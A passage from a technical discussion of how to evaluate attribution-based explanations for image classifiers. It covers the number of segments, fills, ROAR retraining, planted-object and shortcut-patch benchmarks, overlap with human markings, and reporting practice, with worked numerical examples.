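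The 40 versions all used one network architecture and one set of photographs. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) compared eight explanation methods on six architectures and four datasets in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. They report that earlier attempts at consistent evaluation did no better than baselines on this wider range, so SRG's seven rankings may understate how much the results vary elsewhere.

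### Agreement and fit with different numbers of units

As with the document images, agreement between repeated runs favours small sets of units, and the effect can be large. Suppose an image has 16 segments whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.04, and random sampling adds an error of 0.01 to each. The correlation between two runs is then about

$$\frac{0.04^2}{0.04^2 + 0.01^2} = 0.94$$

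If every segment is cut into four parts that share its effect equally, the scores have a standard deviation of only 0.01, and the same error lowers the correlation to 0.50. Restoring it to 0.94 takes 16 times as many samples. Telnoff and colleagues likewise found that document segmentations with fewer regions needed fewer samples to become stable.

A comparison is fairer if each set of units gets enough samples for the agreement between its runs to level off. Even then, agreement doesn't measure correctness. In the food example, more samples would only make the runs agree more closely on the misleading score of zero for sugar.

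Surrogate fit has a similar problem, because R² compares the surrogate's errors with the spread of the model's predictions, and this spread depends on the fill. If the typical error is 0.05 and the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.20, R² is 0.94. A fill that halves the spread lowers R² to 0.75, even if the typical error is still 0.05. The analyst can avoid this by reporting the typical error on the scale of the prediction. If each large segment is made up of whole small ones, the analyst can also test both surrogates on the same images, since every pattern of hidden large segments is also a pattern of hidden small ones.

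Deletion and insertion scores need a common scale too. Hiding one of four segments covers about a quarter of a picture, while hiding one of 100 covers about a hundredth, so the test should measure each step by area or number of words. Pihlgren and Främling removed pixels in equal steps, taking tied pixels within a segment in arbitrary order. They doubt whether such scores can compare different kinds of explanation at all, since people read outlined regions, heat maps and highlighted edges differently.

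### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The analyst computes an explanation for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels, a fixed share of each image, with the mean colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the explanations found the important pixels, the new network should be less accurate. Its accuracy does not drop merely because the fill is unfamiliar, since it was trained on images containing that fill.

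Retraining has a large effect. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with the altered images, not from missing information.

Three common methods that use a network's gradients did no better than a random ranking on this test. Cai and colleagues got a similar result on three smaller datasets and attribute it to negative scores. Part of a kite, for instance, can get a negative score because it is even stronger evidence for another class. ROAR removes the parts with the highest scores first, so this part stays in the picture and the new network learns to recognise kites from it.

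One proposed alternative keeps the top-ranked pixels, blanks the rest and retrains only the network's last layer on a tenth of the training images. A second test removes pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and the combined measure is the area between the two accuracy curves. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 21.5 and plain gradients 2.8. For a Swin Transformer, integrated gradients scored only 3.3, while a smoothed version reached 30.1.

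For theoretical reasons, Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to perform best in the smaller experiments, and they take its success as support for their tests. This reasoning is partly circular because integrated gradients measures each pixel against a blank reference, and the tests use that same reference to blank out pixels.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the label. If an explanation marks exactly the kite for removal, a retrained network can learn to recognise the kite-shaped hole, so a good explanation gets a bad score. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raises this objection, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) treats the information in the mask separately from the information in the remaining pixels.

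Passing ROAR shows that the removed pixels carried information about the label, but not that the explained network used them, because ROAR measures the accuracy of a different network, trained after the pixels are removed. A correct explanation can also fail ROAR. If a document classifier relies on printed identification codes and the analyst removes them, a new network can learn to classify documents almost as well using the rest of the page.

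ROAR also requires a lot of computation with the methods discussed here. Explaining ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images with 1,000 samples each would take about 1.3 billion model calls before any retraining.

### Images with planted objects

Another approach is to build images in which the analyst knows what should matter. Yang and Kim (2019) introduced a benchmark of this kind, BAM, in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted objects into photographs of scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A dog pasted into a bedroom should matter more to the first network than to the second. If a method gives the dog 0.30 for the object network and 0.05 for the scene network (invented figures), the contrast is 0.25, and it is positive, as expected. Yang and Kim found that some methods were more likely than others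 to assign importance to features that mattered less.

Such pictures are also useful for judging fills, because a picture of the bedroom without the dog already exists. Suppose the object network gives "dog" 0.85 with the dog and 0.15 without it, so the true effect of removing the dog is 0.70. If covering the dog with black gives it an importance score of 0.80 and covering it with its mean colour gives 0.30, black is the better substitute here because its score is closer to 0.70. One weakness is that every picture used to train the object network contains an object, so an empty bedroom is also off-distribution.

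A good contrast shows only that a method can identify which of two networks depends more on the object, not that the size of either score is right. A pasted object also has a sharp, known outline, which makes it easier to isolate as one segment than most evidence in ordinary photographs.

### Models trained to take a shortcut

A planted shortcut gives stronger evidence about a single network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment with images of dogs, ships and cars. The researchers added a small patch to a share of the dog training images, which they varied from 0% to at least 95%, and put the same patch on test images of ships. A network that has learned the shortcut classifies these ships as dogs, and an explanation should point to the patch. The researchers measured the share of the top 10% of pixels that fell inside the patch. This share rose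 as they patched more of the dog training images.

The highest possible value of this measure depends on the size of the patch. If the patch covers 2% of the picture, even a perfect explanation scores only 20%, because four fifths of the selected pixels must lie outside the patch. Large segments can lower the score further. Suppose the patch lies in a segment that covers a quarter of the picture, and the explanation correctly ranks this segment first. If the analyst breaks ties between its pixels at random, the expected share is 2/25, or 8%. Comparing sets of units by this measure would therefore favor small segments, even when explanations with larger segments also located the patch.

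*Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a test that trains one classifier on each of 11 training sets. A coloured block, with one colour per class, appears in 0% of the images in the first set, 10% in the second and so on up to 100%. Classifiers that rely more on the block are less accurate on clean images, and a good explanation should give the real content of the images lower scores. The test measures the correlation between this accuracy and these scores. But the correlation can be high even if the explanation ranks the parts of an image incorrectly. If a classifier's confidence on clean images falls from 0.90 to 0.30, removing any part of an image can lower the prediction by at most 0.30, so the scores may shrink whether or not the ranking is correct.

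Finding a planted patch shows that a method can detect a compact cue that the network relies on heavily. The method may still miss a faint texture or a cue spread over the whole image. Accidental shortcuts, such as the identification codes on scanned documents, are a harder test, but the analyst has less control over what the network learned.

### Agreement with human markings

For this test, a person marks the relevant part of an image or text, and the analyst measures how much the marking overlaps with the top-ranked units. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes the usual procedure for images, which is to keep the pixels above a threshold and measure their Jaccard overlap with the marking. In the malaria study by Schallner and colleagues, tuning quickshift raised this overlap sharply, although the classifier had not changed.

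Large segments again limit the overlap. If a marked lesion covers 4% of an image and lies within a segment that covers 10%, selecting that segment gives an overlap of at most 0.4.

A program that finds lesions without using the classifier could get a perfect overlap, so a high score is evidence about the classifier only if such a program scores lower. Hooker and colleagues included this kind of control in ROAR by testing a filter that ranks pixels by how close they are to an edge. An object detector would be a suitable control for explanations made with object-shaped segments.

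### Reporting the units, the fill and the noise

A published score should come with enough detail for someone else to recreate the perturbed inputs. For an image, the details should include the segmentation algorithm and its settings, the number of segments, the fill, the sampling rule and the number of samples. Defaults differ between packages and versions, so "LIME with default settings" is not enough. For text, the details should include whether repeated words form one unit, and for tables, the interval boundaries and the rule for drawing new values.

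The analyst should then change the units and the fill, separately and together. Blücher and colleagues' measurements suggest starting with the fill. The average prediction under random removal varied by 0.188 between fills, 0.074 between numbers of segments and 0.037 between segment shapes. These figures measure changes in the network's predictions, not in the explanations, and segment shape still matters for isolating a small cue. The choices also interact, since simple fills such as the mean colour disturbed the network less when segments were large, while inpainting worked better with small ones.

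Repeated runs with new random samples show how much of the difference between two explanations is noise. With two segmentations, two fills, five runs and 1,000 samples per run, the check takes 20,000 model calls for one prediction, so an analyst with many predictions would check only some of them. Before comparing scores from different segmentations, the analyst has to convert them to the same areas, for example by adding up the scores of the small segments inside each larger one.

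Suppose the scores from two runs with the same fill have a correlation of 0.90 for either fill, and those from runs with different fills have a correlation of 0.60. A standard correction for noise divides the second figure by the square root of the product of the first two:

$$\frac{0.60}{\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.90}} = 0.67$$

The two fills would therefore produce different explanations even with unlimited samples. If runs with the same fill had a correlation of 0.65, the corrected correlation between the two fills would be 0.92, and most of the apparent disagreement would be sampling noise.

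Taking more samples resolves differences in ranking caused by random sampling, but not those caused by the choice of fill. If the snow segment ranks first with a black fill and last with an inpainted fill in every run, the analyst should report both rankings and name the fill used for each.
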